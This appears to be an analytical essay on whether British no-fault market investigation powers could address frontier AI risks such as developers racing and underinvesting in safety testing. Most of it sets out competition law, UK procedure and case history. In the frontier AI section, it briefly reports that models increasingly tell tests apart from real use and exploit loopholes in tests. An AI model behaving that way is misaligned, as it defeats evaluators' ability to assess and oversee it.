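# Could no-fault market investigation powers address systemic risks from frontier AI development?

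## What a market investigation is, and which AI risks are in question

In March 2009 the Competition Commission, then one of Britain's competition authorities, told BAA, which owned seven British airports, to sell three of them. The Commission did not find that BAA had broken any law, and it did not need to. It objected that airports which could have competed with each other had a single owner, as the Competition Appeal Tribunal explained in *BAA Limited v Competition Commission* (2012).

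BAA had been through a market investigation, which is an in-depth inquiry into a whole market. After one, a competition authority can make a no-fault intervention, meaning it can order changes based on how the market works without finding that anyone broke the law. Some of these orders are structural remedies, which change who owns what, as with the airports. Others are behavioural remedies, which govern how firms act, for example by capping a price or making them disclose information or share data. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took over the British power from the Competition Commission in 2014.

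Whether the same power could do anything about the dangers of the most advanced AI depends on how that power differs from the rest of competition law.

### What the ordinary tools have to prove

Most competition law works by banning certain conduct. Whish (2020), in *New Competition Tool*, a study for the European Commission, describes two bans in UK law, both modelled on EU ones. One covers agreements between firms whose object or effect is to prevent, restrict or distort competition. A clear example is a cartel, in which rivals fix prices or share out customers. An authority has to prove that the firms had an agreement and that it was meant to harm competition or did harm it.

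The other ban covers abuse of a dominant position. Size alone is legal. The authority has to prove both that a firm dominates a market and that it abused its position, perhaps by refusing to supply a customer who also buys from a rival. A firm that breaks either ban may be fined and may have to pay damages to anyone it harmed.

Merger control does not require wrongdoing, but it applies only when companies merge. The authority examines a single deal and must show that it would damage competition. Sweden's competition act, as amended by Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i konkurrenslagen (2008:579)* (2026), forbids a merger that is likely to significantly impede effective competition.

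None of this fits BAA well. Its airports could not form a cartel with each other because they had one owner. Owning Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted together was not in itself an abuse, and the Commission had no new merger to review. When the Swedish government asked parliament for a market investigation power in 2026, it argued more generally that a growing number of competition problems lie outside the direct reach of competition law, and that existing rules offer no remedy for the harm that some market structures do. The argument appears in *Nya verktyg för stärkt konkurrens i privat och offentlig verksamhet*, a report by the Swedish parliament's industry committee (Näringsutskottet).

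### The three marks of a market investigation

Copenhagen Economics' *Market investigation tools* (2026), a consultancy's survey of the European versions of the power, identifies three defining features. The authority can act before anyone has infringed competition law, it takes a forward-looking approach, and it usually deals with a whole sector.

As Whish points out, a finding against a market does not mean that the companies in it have broken the law. They pay no fine for past conduct, and nobody can claim compensation from them based on the finding. They may still have to change their conduct, sometimes at great expense.

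Because a market investigation looks forward, the authority asks whether the market will work well in future and what would help it do so, rather than who was at fault. With BAA, the aim was to have three separately owned London airports competing for business. This relied on a prediction that separate owners would compete, which could be wrong in ways that a finding about a past price-fixing meeting could not.

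The market-wide scope matters most where no single firm is the problem. According to Copenhagen Economics, the CMA's retail banking investigation found that customers rarely reacted to differences in price and service, so many banks had little reason to compete hard for current accounts. A case against one bank would not have addressed this. An order at the end of a market investigation can bind every firm in the market, whereas an order in a merger or abuse case binds only the companies involved. BAA is a slightly awkward example because the investigation centred on one company. Copenhagen Economics allows for such cases but treats them as occasional.

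A market investigation, like a market study (which Germany and others call a sector inquiry), involves months of fact-finding about a market. But a study can only make recommendations to the government or to firms, and relies on them to act. A market investigation, by contrast, lets the British authority impose remedies directly through a legally enforceable order, as it explained in its submission to a 2025 OECD meeting (CMA's *Market Studies and other Market Analysis Tools for Competition Authorities* (2025)). Many more countries have market studies than market investigations.

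### How common the power is

Seven European countries had the power by the start of 2026. Copenhagen Economics lists them with the number of investigations that each had opened by that January:

| Country | In effect since | Market investigations | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2003 | at least 21 | a wide variety |
| Greece | 2011 | 3 | construction, press distribution, fuel |
| Iceland | 2013 | 1 | fuel |
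| Germany | 2023 | 2 | wholesale fuel, waste management |
| Italy | 2024 | 3, all ongoing | air travel, farm supply, school books |
| Denmark | 2024 | 1, ongoing | private insurance |
| Norway | 2025 | none | |

The British figure dates from March 2023 and is now too low, but it is still about twice the total for the other six countries, so most of the evidence about the outcomes of these investigations is British. Three of the other six countries have investigated fuel markets. None of the markets on the list resembles a market for a dangerous new technology.

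Cullen International (2026), a regulatory research firm, also counts seven, but the 31 countries it covers do not include Iceland, so its seven must include a country that Copenhagen Economics leaves out. The exact number depends on what counts as a power of this kind, but it is rising. The Swedish parliament adopted its version on 6 May 2026, and the law took effect on 1 August. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Sweden adopts major reform of its competition law regime* (2026), the original proposal would have let the authority order companies to sell businesses, but the final act expressly rules this out. The Dutch and Belgian authorities have also asked for the power. Outside Europe, Whish found comparable provisions in Mexico and South Africa, both of which allow forced sales.

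### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering questions about chemistry. Developers are the companies that train frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Evaluation is the testing of a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, by its developer or an outside body. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that in 2025 several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies released them with additional safeguards. The report also warns that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from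 real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Good evaluation is therefore probably getting more expensive, which would add to any reasons developers already have to skimp on it.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines systemic risk and attaches duties to it. In substance, a systemic risk arises specifically from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread at scale through the products and companies that build on a model. An example would be a model that could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues instead use the term for broad effects, such as those on jobs and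 human autonomy, and place biological weapons under malicious use. For market investigations, the relevant meaning is close to the Act's, namely large-scale harm to the public from the most capable models, whoever uses them and wherever.

Much of that harm would fall on people who had no say in it. Economists call a cost to people outside a transaction an externality. A safety externality is the expected harm that a developer's choices impose on people who are neither its customers nor its owners. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, for example, the patients suffer even if they neither bought the model nor own shares in the company that trained it.

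Racing, finally, means cutting safety work or time to release a model or reach a capability before a rival. Suppose a developer has planned eight weeks of testing, hears that a competitor will launch next month, and ships after three. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how a company that spends less on responsible development improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which can give the others a reason to cut their spending too.

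### Two problems that look alike

The two safety problems that a market investigation might conceivably address are racing and underinvestment in evaluation. Underinvestment means that developers spend less on testing than they would if they bore all the harm that testing could prevent.

Racing and underinvestment in safety often occur together, and a developer in a hurry will usually test less. But they have different causes. Racing requires a rival, while even a company with no competitors would have too little reason to pay for tests that mainly protect strangers. If that is right, removing the competition would end the race but leave some of the underinvestment in place.

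Competition does not always reduce safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI to other firms. Unsafe AI imposes costs on those firms, so they will pay more for a safer system, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety. In the model, competition among the buying firms generally increases that investment. But the incentive depends on costs that the buyers bear, so harm to outsiders affects the provider's decision only if somebody in the supply chain has to pay for it.

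A no-fault power is tempting for both problems because either can arise without any developer breaking a rule. Each developer may be responding sensibly to what the others do, and one that slowed down alone might lose ground. Unlike a fine on one developer, an order binding all of them would let each slow down without falling behind the others.

### An untested idea

No author or public body appears to have proposed using market investigations to make frontier AI safer, so there is no draft order or decided case to examine. The idea is an extrapolation from the power's use in very different markets, such as airports and banking.

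Competition authorities have taken an interest in AI, but for reasons other than safety. In 2024 the CMA widened a market investigation into cloud computing, the renting out of computing power, to cover AI models. Cooley's *CMA reports signal tighter scrutiny of AI model markets* (2024) describes the purpose as assessing how those models might affect competition in cloud services. When Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in Britain in November 2026, the authority turned to consumer law, which requires companies to treat customers fairly and not mislead them (CMA, 2026). That law helps people who use the product but does little for others the product might harm.

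When writers on AI safety do discuss competition law, they sometimes treat it as an obstacle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that the threat of scrutiny under competition law (called antitrust in the US) may deter developers from working together on safety. In a market investigation, the competition authority would instead tell developers what to do about safety. Whether it could do so depends on three questions.

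The most basic question is whether racing and weak evaluation are the kind of problem a market investigation is suited to address. The Competition Commission broke up BAA so that London's airports would compete harder, whereas the complaint about racing is that developers already compete too hard. Anyone who wants to use the power on AI has to show either that these safety failures are also competition failures, or that the case for no-fault intervention extends to other market failures.

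Even if the economic argument is sound, the statutes may not cover the problem. The British test is whether a feature of a market prevents, restricts or distorts competition, which does not obviously cover harm to people who never bought anything. Iceland's act refers to conditions that limit competition "to the detriment of the public interest", which sounds broader but still requires an effect on competition.

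Even a well-founded order must be effective, fair and timely. According to the CMA, BAA sold Stansted only in 2013, four years after the Commission's decision and after repeated court proceedings. Frontier models do not stay at the frontier for four years. A faster procedure would give companies less opportunity to test the authority's evidence and answer its predictions, even though nobody has accused them of breaking the law.

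## Why the law may intervene when nobody has done wrong

The argument for giving orders to companies that have obeyed the law has four premises:

1. A market can harm buyers while every firm in it obeys the law.
2. Prohibitions cannot cure this harm, because there is no conduct to prohibit.
3. A forward-looking order is not a punishment. It carries no fine for the past, no damages and no finding of guilt.
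4. An expert, independent body may therefore impose the burden, as long as it respects proportionality. This means that the order must suit its aim, burden firms no more than necessary and not be out of balance with its benefit.

It is easier to show that a lawful market can do harm than to justify letting a regulator break up a lawful company. But critics have objected to every step of the argument.

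### How a lawful market can harm its customers

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, with no others nearby. Each sells 500 litres an hour at a margin of 10p a litre, and so makes £50 an hour. The owners have never communicated. If one owner cut the price by 4p and attracted every driver, that station would sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 6p and make £60. But the other owner can see the new price from across the road and matches it after an hour. Each station then sells 500 litres an hour at a margin of 6p and makes £30. The owner who cut the price first gains £10 in the first hour and loses £20 in every hour after that.

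So neither owner cuts the price, and drivers go on paying the extra 4p. Economists call this tacit coordination, or tacit collusion. Firms keep prices up because each expects the others to respond to a cut, even though they have made no agreement.

Something similar happened in the British cement industry. Fletcher, in *Market Investigations for Digital Platforms*, describes a 2014 investigation in which the Competition Commission found that the market's structure and the firms' conduct together led to coordination and higher prices. It responded with a forced sale and with measures to make the market less transparent, so that producers could not follow each other's moves so easily. (Fletcher, an economist, was on the CMA's board when she wrote this.)

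In banking, the problem starts with customers rarely switching. *Trendy Antitrust for Digital Markets*, a white paper from ICLE, a law and economics research centre wary of market investigations, reports that a substantial proportion of British customers were paying above-average prices for below-average service. No bank could easily fix this alone, because a bank that made it easier to leave would lose some of its own customers while its rivals' customers stayed where they were. Fletcher makes the same point about energy suppliers and calls such markets "stuck", because even a change that would raise trust in the whole industry is in no single company's interest.

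Private dentistry may be a current example. *Update on the CMA's private dentistry market study* (Cardell, 2026) calls the problems there systemic, and punishing one dentist would not fix them. Patients cannot make well-informed choices, some regions are short of staff, and government decisions about public dentistry affect what private practices do.

Matching prices and loyal customers do not prove harm. Two petrol stations that compete fiercely will also charge the same price, because drivers would avoid the more expensive one, and a bank's customers may simply like their bank. An authority therefore needs other evidence. *A World Class Competition Regime* (2001), the British Department of Trade and Industry paper that proposed the present power, suggested looking at profits, productivity, barriers to new firms and similar markets abroad. None of these is conclusive either. High profits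 may come from a monopoly or from a better product, so it matters how long they last and whether the whole industry earns them.

### Why a ban does not help

A ban on cartels does not cover the petrol stations, because their owners have made no agreement. Parliament could in theory forbid them to match each other's prices, but then an owner whose rival had just cut prices would have to keep charging more. *Introduction to The Neal Report and the Crisis in Antitrust* (Hovenkamp, 2009) reprints a 1968 report to the White House that recognises this difficulty and states that competition law "cannot order the several firms to ignore each other's existence".

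The bank is no easier to prosecute, because neither it nor its customers commit an offence when the customers stay. Whish writes that the harm in British investigations has come from sources such as a market with few sellers, customers' reluctance to switch, or government policy, and that the prohibitions could not have dealt with any of these.

European officials saw the same enforcement gap. The European Commission's *New Competition Tool (‘NCT’)*, a 2020 plan for an EU-wide power, covered markets that were already working badly, including those prone to tacit collusion. The Commission warned that software that tracks rivals' behaviour could spread such collusion to markets with more sellers. The plan also covered markets at risk of "tipping", where one company pulls so far ahead that nobody can catch up, and the Commission wanted to act before that happened. The general power never became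 law, but according to ICLE, a weaker form of it ended up in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms.

Existing law may reach further than this suggests, because EU law recognises "collective dominance", in which several firms together hold the position that a single dominant firm would hold. The Department of Trade and Industry thought in 2001 that this concept might one day cover some of the same cases, but nearly twenty years later Whish was still describing uncertainty about how it worked. Even if the two petrol stations are collectively dominant, someone still has to explain why matching each other's prices is an abuse.

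Sector rules are a more serious alternative. Banks, energy suppliers and telephone companies already have regulators. ICLE worries that market investigations will overlap with those regulators' work, and that authorities will come to prefer these investigations to ordinary cases because they allow strong remedies with less proof. The British record is somewhat reassuring. Although sector regulators had rules of their own, they asked the CMA or its predecessor for four of the 19 investigations that Whish counted by 2020. The four covered railway carriages, films on pay television, energy and investment consultants.

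Whish adds that no company in those 19 cases argued that the authority should have used the prohibitions instead. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a case under the prohibitions could have ended in a fine for the company. The CMA does consider the prohibitions first as a matter of policy, though the statute does not require it to.

### Why an order is not a punishment, and why it can still hurt

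Whish describes British market investigations as inquisitorial, not accusatorial. According to Fletcher, the authority can even object to conduct that benefits customers now if that conduct is likely to weaken competition and hurt them later. Such a finding is weak evidence about whether the company behaved badly.

Governments often impose costs on people they do not blame. A town that closes a road to cars may put a petrol station there out of business without accusing the owner of wrongdoing. But fining the owner for having traded there before the closure would be unfair.

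But a forced sale can cost a company more than any fine. In 2001 the maximum British fine was 10% of a firm's UK turnover in the market concerned, for up to three years. A firm with £100 million a year of such turnover therefore risked at most £30 million. If it had to sell a business worth £400 million to it, and buyers who knew it had no choice offered only £350 million, it would lose £50 million without having done anything wrong.

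An owner forced to sell a business receives the sale price, whereas a company that is fined gets nothing in return. The owner's loss is therefore usually much smaller than the value of the business, but that does not make it fair. Companies that merge know from the start that the authority may undo the deal, whereas a company that has run the same business lawfully for years has had no such warning. The Department of Trade and Industry called forced sales in market inquiries "particularly radical" and asked whether ministers should keep the power to overrule a major break-up.

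If an order doesn't blame a firm, that answers the complaint that the firm has been condemned unfairly. The firm can still object to the cost of complying, and the answer to that objection has to rest on who makes the order and how tightly the law limits them.

### The case for an independent body, and the risk of error

The Department of Trade and Industry thought that competition authorities relying on sound economic analysis were better placed than ministers to repair markets. The authorities would have to show that any forced sale was necessary and proportionate. Britain also separated the people who open an investigation from those who decide it. According to Whish, a group of three to five people who had no part in opening the investigation runs it, so that nobody sets out to confirm their own suspicion.

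Even careful experts make mistakes, and the fear of mistakes can deter investment. A company deciding whether to build a factory that would make it the market leader may build a smaller one, or none, if it expects an authority to break it up once it succeeds. *Submission from Robert Lande* supports no-fault rules against monopolies but accepts that penalising all of them could send a "perverse signal" to firms that compete hard and fairly.

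Market investigations give firms less legal certainty than prohibitions do, as Fletcher concedes. A prohibition builds up a body of decided cases from which companies can learn what to avoid, while a market investigation depends on the facts of one market. Investigations can also last up to three years, which the CMA admitted in its *Update on our approach to market interventions* (2026) burdens businesses and leaves them uncertain.

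Defenders can answer that failing to intervene can also be a mistake. If the authority wrongly leaves the two petrol stations alone, drivers go on overpaying. The CMA's guidance reduces the risk of intervening wrongly by ruling out investigations of very small markets and of problems that will soon pass. This answer is reasonable for a modest remedy, such as making banks publish comparable prices, because the authority can withdraw it if it fails. It is much less convincing for a break-up, which is hard to reverse.

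These powers also face a democratic objection. Fletcher notes that British authorities impose, without parliamentary review, the kind of measures that other countries would usually pass as legislation. ICLE calls the danger "market engineering", in which officials design markets to their own taste. Britain has responded by letting experts decide but restricting the question they may ask.

### How Britain narrowed the question

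Britain investigated monopolies for half a century before it adopted EU-style prohibitions in the Competition Act 1998. In 1948 Parliament created the Monopolies and Restrictive Practices Commission to examine industries in which one firm or group controlled at least a third of supply. The Commission judged whether the state of an industry harmed the public interest, and ministers decided what to do about it.

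The Fair Trading Act 1973 kept this division of labour and lowered the threshold to a quarter of supply. Besides single large firms, it covered "complex monopolies", in which several firms together held a quarter of the market and behaved in ways that restricted competition. The Act applied even if the firms had not agreed to do so or had not acted voluntarily. The petrol stations would have fitted this description well, and the authorities used the provision to investigate supermarkets and new cars.

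Under the 1973 public interest test, the commission could consider anything that seemed relevant. The Act mentioned competition, consumers and new products, but also exports and a balanced spread of industry and jobs around the country. An inquiry could therefore take account of people who never bought anything in the market.

The Enterprise Act 2002 replaced the public interest test with a competition test. The Department of Trade and Industry argued that a separate public interest test looked "anomalous and outdated" now that, under the Competition Act 1998, agreements and monopolies were judged by their effect on competition. It also expected inquiries to deal better with the harm from weak competition if the law required them to focus on it. The department wanted to remove ministers from nearly all decisions, partly to give businesses more certainty.

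These reasons support each other. A minister who accepts higher prices to save jobs in one town can answer to voters for that choice. A panel of economists and lawyers has no mandate from voters, so it is easier to trust with the final decision if its question is narrow and at least partly technical. Ministers kept a role only where exceptional public interests, such as national security, were at stake.

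The reform also limited which benefits could excuse a restriction of competition. The Department had considered following EU practice, under which environmental, social and health benefits might count, but Parliament chose a shorter list of benefits to customers: lower prices, better quality, more choice and more innovation. Even the longer list would have given the authority only more reasons not to intervene, and no power to act against a health risk in a market where competition was working.

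The narrowing may now be partly reversed. The UK government's January 2026 consultation, *Refining our competition regime*, calls independent competition regulation the "bedrock" of the British approach. But the government also proposed to replace the competition test with one based on adverse effects on consumers. Cleary Gottlieb's *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation* objects that the current test is "already exceptionally broad". Freshfields, another law firm, says the new test would let the CMA impose remedies without first making an empirical finding. Both firms advise companies that might face such remedies, but their point fits the government's own reasoning in 2001, since a wider question gives less reason to leave the answer to unelected experts.

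### Why the American proposals failed

President Lyndon Johnson had asked Phil Neal, dean of the University of Chicago's law school, to lead the task force that produced the 1968 report. The report proposed a Concentrated Industries Act for large industries in which four or fewer firms had long held at least 70% of sales. A special panel of judges, advised by its own economists, could have ordered firms with 15% or more of the market to shrink. According to Hovenkamp, the aim was to leave no firm with more than 12%.

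In some ways this resembled a British market investigation. The Act provided only forward-looking remedies, with no criminal penalties or damages. A firm could also resist a break-up by proving that it would lose substantial economies of scale, the savings from producing in large quantities.

Later proposals went further. Between 1972 and 1975 Senator Philip Hart repeatedly introduced a bill that would have made monopoly power itself unlawful. According to *Woodstock Antitrust* (First, 2018), such power would have been presumed if, for example, four or fewer companies had half the sales in a market for three years out of five, or if a company's average after-tax return was above 15% of its net worth over five years out of seven. In 1976 Hart introduced a narrower bill against monopolies, which would have spared a firm from break-up if breaking it up meant a substantial loss of economies of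 scale.

The legal scholars Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner made the best-known argument in their 1978 treatise on competition law: "Even innocently obtained monopoly can and likely will produce monopoly pricing." If customers pay the same inflated price whether or not a company got its monopoly innocently, a court gains little by spending years on the question. The government's case against IBM, which lasted from 1969 to 1982, made this argument seem like common sense.

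Another law professor, John Flynn, put the idea to a national commission on competition law in July 1978, according to Dougherty, Kirkwood and Hurwitz. Flynn wanted the government to be able to challenge a lasting monopoly without proving objectionable conduct, which he expected to shorten cases and improve remedies. Handler and Steuer explain in *Attempts to Monopolize and No-Fault Monopolization* (1980) that the commission agreed that confused legal standards were causing delay and weak remedies. But it only recommended that Congress look into the matter. Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980, and according to First, nothing came of any of these proposals.

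Politics explains part of this. Johnson did not stand for re-election in 1968, and his successor, Richard Nixon, appointed a rival task force under the economist George Stigler. But the economics was changing too. Neal's group relied on a theory that market structure determines how firms behave, and that their behaviour determines how well the market serves buyers. If so, an authority can predict harm from market shares alone. Stigler had argued that a few large firms might still compete hard, depending on what they knew about each other, and other economists doubted that high reported profits were evidence of monopoly power. Robert Bork, a member of Neal's own group, wrote a fierce dissent. Hovenkamp concludes that the report followed the orthodoxy of its day shortly before that orthodoxy collapsed.

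Neal's group had chosen fixed thresholds because they thought that no court could gather and weigh every fact about a market, and that businesses needed clear rules. This made the whole bill depend on one general theory about concentration. When economists abandoned the theory, nobody had much reason to keep the 70% threshold. The British approach is slower and harder for companies to predict, but it requires evidence of harm in the particular market, so an economist can reject Neal's theory and still accept what the Competition Commission found about cement.

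### What a new use would have to show

The four premises support an order in a new field only if the harm lasts and comes from the market as a whole. An investigation that takes two or three years cannot help with a problem that disappears within a year. If a single company is responsible, the authority should normally bring a case against that company. The first premise also covers only harm to buyers, not harm to third parties.

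A no-fault investigation is also justified only if there is a gap in other law. Being more convenient than a prosecution or action by an existing regulator is not enough. For frontier AI, a European authority would have to explain what the EU AI Act's duties on developers do not cover.

Finally, the remedy has to act on the cause. Telling the two petrol stations to compete harder would achieve nothing, because each would still see the other's sign. Helping a third owner to open nearby might work, because a newcomer with no customers has more to gain from a low price. Whish reports that, under the CMA's guidance, the authority would not investigate a global market if a remedy under British law was unlikely to have a discernible effect. This condition is awkward for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco and sell worldwide. The CMA would need grounds to expect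 that an order made in London would change how they test their models.

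## The British test and powers, step by step

Part 4 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* requires the CMA to answer two questions in order. It must first decide whether something about a market harms competition. If so, it must decide what remedy to impose. Most stages have a deadline:

| Stage | Sections of the Act | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Market study (optional) | 130A to 131B | 12 months |
| Reference for a market investigation | 131 to 133 | same day as the study's report, if there was a study |
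| Investigation, provisional findings and final report | 134 to 137 | 18 months, plus up to 6 |
| Order or undertakings | 138 to 138B, 159 to 161 | 6 months, plus up to 4 |
| Monitoring and review | 162 and 162A | none |

An undertaking is a binding promise that a firm gives the CMA, often in place of an order. A case that starts with a market study can take three years to reach an order, or three years and ten months with both extensions. Skipping the study saves up to a year. A minister can shorten any of these periods without a new Act of Parliament, but cannot lengthen them beyond the figures in the table.

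The government wants a faster procedure. Bird & Bird's *UK Government launches consultation on reforms to competition regime* describes a proposal to replace the study and the investigation, which now have separate tests, with a single review and a single test. The CMA would investigate for up to six months and then publish either a final report or a provisional decision that there was an adverse effect. It would settle milder remedies within 18 months of the start and more intrusive ones within 24, which would still be a long time in frontier AI. The government announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech of May 2026, and the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in *Pushing ahead*, takes this as confirmation that the government intends to proceed.

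### From market study to reference

The CMA opens a market study by publishing a notice. Under section 130A, it considers whether something about the supply or purchase of goods or services has, or may have, "effects adverse to the interests of consumers", and what would help. The private dentistry study is at this stage. The CMA launched it in March 2026, so the report is due by March 2027. One emerging finding, which Cardell published in November, is that commercial targets and incentives may not work in patients' best interests. The CMA can pursue that concern in a market study without showing that dentists compete too little.

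The CMA could probably study AI developers' testing in the same way, if weak testing might harm people who use the models. But it could not order anything at the end of the study. According to the CMA's February 2026 guidance, a study can lead to advice, recommendations, undertakings or a reference, which formally starts a market investigation.

If the CMA proposes a reference after a study, or proposes to turn down a request for one, it must publish the proposal and consult those whose interests the decision would substantially affect. Until January 2025, the chapter of the Act on *Market Studies and market investigation references* also required the CMA to publish any such proposal within six months of starting the study. Parliament has repealed that deadline, though older descriptions of the procedure mention it. If the CMA decides against a reference, it cannot make one in the next two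 years without a new study, unless circumstances have materially changed, as they usually would have in AI.

The CMA can also open a market investigation without a market study, as it did for mobile radio network services. In either case, it needs "reasonable grounds for suspecting" that a feature of a market prevents, restricts or distorts competition in the UK. This threshold is low because the CMA does not have to prove anything until the investigation itself.

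Eight sector regulators can also make references. They cover finance, payments, communications, energy, water, railways, aviation and Northern Ireland's utilities, and none is responsible for AI. The CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026) records that only the CMA actively used these powers in the sectors it shares with these regulators during the year it covers. Ministers can refer a market if the CMA has declined to, but they need the same grounds for suspicion.

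### What counts as a feature

Section 131 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* defines a feature of a market as any of the following:

- the structure of the market, or any aspect of it, such as one company owning all the main London airports
- the conduct of anyone who sells or buys in the market, such as two petrol stations matching each other's prices
- the conduct of the sellers' or buyers' customers, such as staying with the same bank for decades

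Conduct includes failing to act, and it can be unintentional. The authority therefore doesn't need to show that a bank wanted its customers to be passive, or that the customers chose to be. Under this definition, a developer's failure to test a model, or its customers' failure to ask about testing, could be a feature of a market.

A "market in the United Kingdom" includes the British part of a wider market, so OpenAI and Anthropic are not exempt from investigation merely because they sell worldwide from San Francisco. But the CMA has to find an effect on competition in the UK.

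### The first question: is there an adverse effect on competition?

Under section 134(2), there is an adverse effect on competition if a feature of the market, or a combination of features, "prevents, restricts or distorts competition" in selling or buying goods or services anywhere in the UK. Unlike the Swedish merger test, this definition does not include "significantly" or an equivalent word, so a modest effect can satisfy it. The effect also does not have to occur in the market that has the feature. For instance, a feature of the market for AI models could qualify because it weakens competition in cloud computing.

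This breadth is of limited use for AI safety, because every way of meeting the definition requires an effect on competition. An untested model may be very dangerous, but unless the lack of testing also weakens competition, the CMA must answer no to the first question and does not consider the second.

Under the guidance, the CMA looks at how firms compete, at results such as prices, profits and quality, and at possible sources of harm and anything that offsets them. It also considers which products belong in the market, but it does not have to draw the boundary precisely. This helps with frontier AI, where it would be hard to say exactly which models compete with each other.

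The guidance also allows the CMA to focus on a few key issues, and gather only the evidence relevant to them, when it needs a result quickly, for example to shape a new market. But a complex case in which it expects to impose remedies will typically get a more rigorous assessment. An investigation of frontier AI would probably be both urgent and complex, and the guidance does not specify which approach the CMA should take in that situation.

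The CMA's chair appoints a group to decide the case. The group publishes provisional findings so that firms can respond before it reaches a final view. The Act sets no separate deadline for this step, so the group must fit it into its 18 months. It can extend that period once, by up to six months, for "special reasons". The final report must contain the group's decisions and its reasons for them.

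### The second question: what should the remedy be?

Once the CMA has found an adverse effect on competition, section 134(4) requires it to decide whether to act itself, whether to recommend that others act, and what the action should be. It must have regard to the need for "as comprehensive a solution as is reasonable and practicable". Section 138 then requires it to take whatever action it considers reasonable and practicable, so it cannot decline to act merely because acting would be unpopular.

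It can aim the remedy at the adverse effect on competition, the resulting harm to customers, or both. Helping a third petrol station to open would address the lack of competition between the first two. Capping their margins would protect drivers from the effects of that lack of competition without fixing it.

The Act calls such harm a detrimental effect on customers and limits it to four forms:

- higher prices
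- lower quality
- less choice
- less innovation

The harm must fall on present or future customers, though it can occur in any UK market. This excludes harm to patients when criminals use an AI model to attack their hospital.

Section 138(6) also restricts how the CMA can address future risks. If customers have not yet suffered, the CMA cannot address only the harm it expects. It must also address the adverse effect on competition. Suppose the CMA found that weak competition between AI developers would eventually lower the quality of their models, but had not done so yet. The CMA could not just order a minimum quality and leave competition as weak as before.

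The Act requires the CMA to consider the need for a comprehensive solution, and permits but does not require it to consider the relevant customer benefits that a remedy would remove. These are lower prices, higher quality, greater choice or more innovation that result from the feature under investigation. A benefit must already exist or be likely to arrive within a reasonable period, and customers must be unlikely to get it without the feature. Suppose one company owns both bus lines in a town and sells a ticket that works on either. If separate owners probably wouldn't offer such a ticket, it counts as a relevant customer benefit, and the CMA may consider it before ordering the company to sell a line.

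### Retail banking through the test

Inertia is among the customer behaviours that the CMA's guidance says it looks for, and it was the source of the problem in retail banking. Customers staying with their bank out of habit counted as a feature of the market, because the definition covers customers' conduct, including a failure to act. This inertia restricted competition because few customers would move to a bank that improved its current account or leave one that let its account get worse. The above-average prices and below-average service that ICLE describes match the first two forms of harm in the Act. The second question was then how to get customers to respond to better offers, or how to protect those who would not.

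### From final report to later review

The CMA has six months after its final report to accept undertakings from the firms or impose an order. It can extend this deadline once by up to four months for special reasons, and for longer if a firm delays the work by withholding information. Its remedy must be consistent with the report unless circumstances have materially changed or there is another special reason. That exception would matter in AI because a new generation of models could appear between the report and the order.

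The *Enterprise Act 2002* also lets the CMA run an implementation trial of a remedy before deciding whether to adopt it. The CMA might have some banks send customers one letter about switching and other banks send a different one, then require the version that worked better. A trial can push back the six-month deadline.

After making an order, the CMA has a duty to monitor whether firms carry out their undertakings and orders, and a separate duty to monitor effectiveness, according to the section titles that Better Regulation, a legal information service, lists for this part of the Act. The second duty matters because a firm may comply fully with a remedy that achieves nothing. The CMA can later vary or revoke an order, or release a firm from an undertaking.

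### What Schedule 8 lets an order contain

Schedule 8 to the *Enterprise Act 2002* lists what an order can do. Its main powers are these:

- ban an agreement or require the parties to end it (paragraph 2)
- stop firms from refusing to supply, from forcing customers to buy one thing to get another, or from discriminating on price (paragraphs 3 to 5)
- regulate prices, if the final report has identified them as needing action (paragraph 8)
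- require a firm to supply goods or services, or to supply them to a particular standard (paragraph 10)
- require a firm to run some activities separately from others (paragraph 11)
- restrict acquisitions or break up a business (paragraphs 12 and 13)
- require a firm to publish information or give it to the CMA (paragraphs 17 and 19)
- appoint somebody to monitor compliance (paragraph 20C)

Disclosure is the easiest safety duty to find in this list. Under paragraph 17, an order can require a supplier to publish any information about its goods or services that the CMA considers appropriate, which could include the results of a safety evaluation. It can also forbid publication, which would be useful if the results might help an attacker. Paragraph 17 applies only to goods and services that a firm supplies, so it may not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own use. Paragraph 19 has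 no such limit. An order under it can require any person to give information to the CMA and can provide for the CMA to publish it.

No paragraph mentions testing, but paragraph 10 comes closest. It allows an order to require a firm to supply a service to a particular standard and to do whatever the CMA considers appropriate to help it meet that standard. An order might set a reliability standard for AI models and require tests to show that a model meets it. The paragraph covers a firm that "is to supply" a service as well as one that already does, so the tests could come before release, but training a model or using it only inside the company does not count as supply.

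A bolder argument would make a model's release depend on a test. Paragraph 2 allows an order to prohibit agreements, and paragraph 22 allows a prohibition to apply unless the CMA or another person consents. Together they might let the CMA forbid a developer from signing contracts for a new model until an outside evaluator had approved the model. A developer would surely object that Parliament meant paragraph 2 to cover agreements that restrict competition, not every sale of a product.

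Auditing is harder to fit within these powers. A monitor under paragraph 20C can check whether a firm is complying with an order. If an order required certain tests, for example, an outside expert could check that the developer had run them. The monitor can also settle disputes about what the order requires, and those decisions bind both the firm and the CMA. But the monitor's job is to enforce the order, and paragraph 20C does not create a general power to inspect a developer and report any dangers found.

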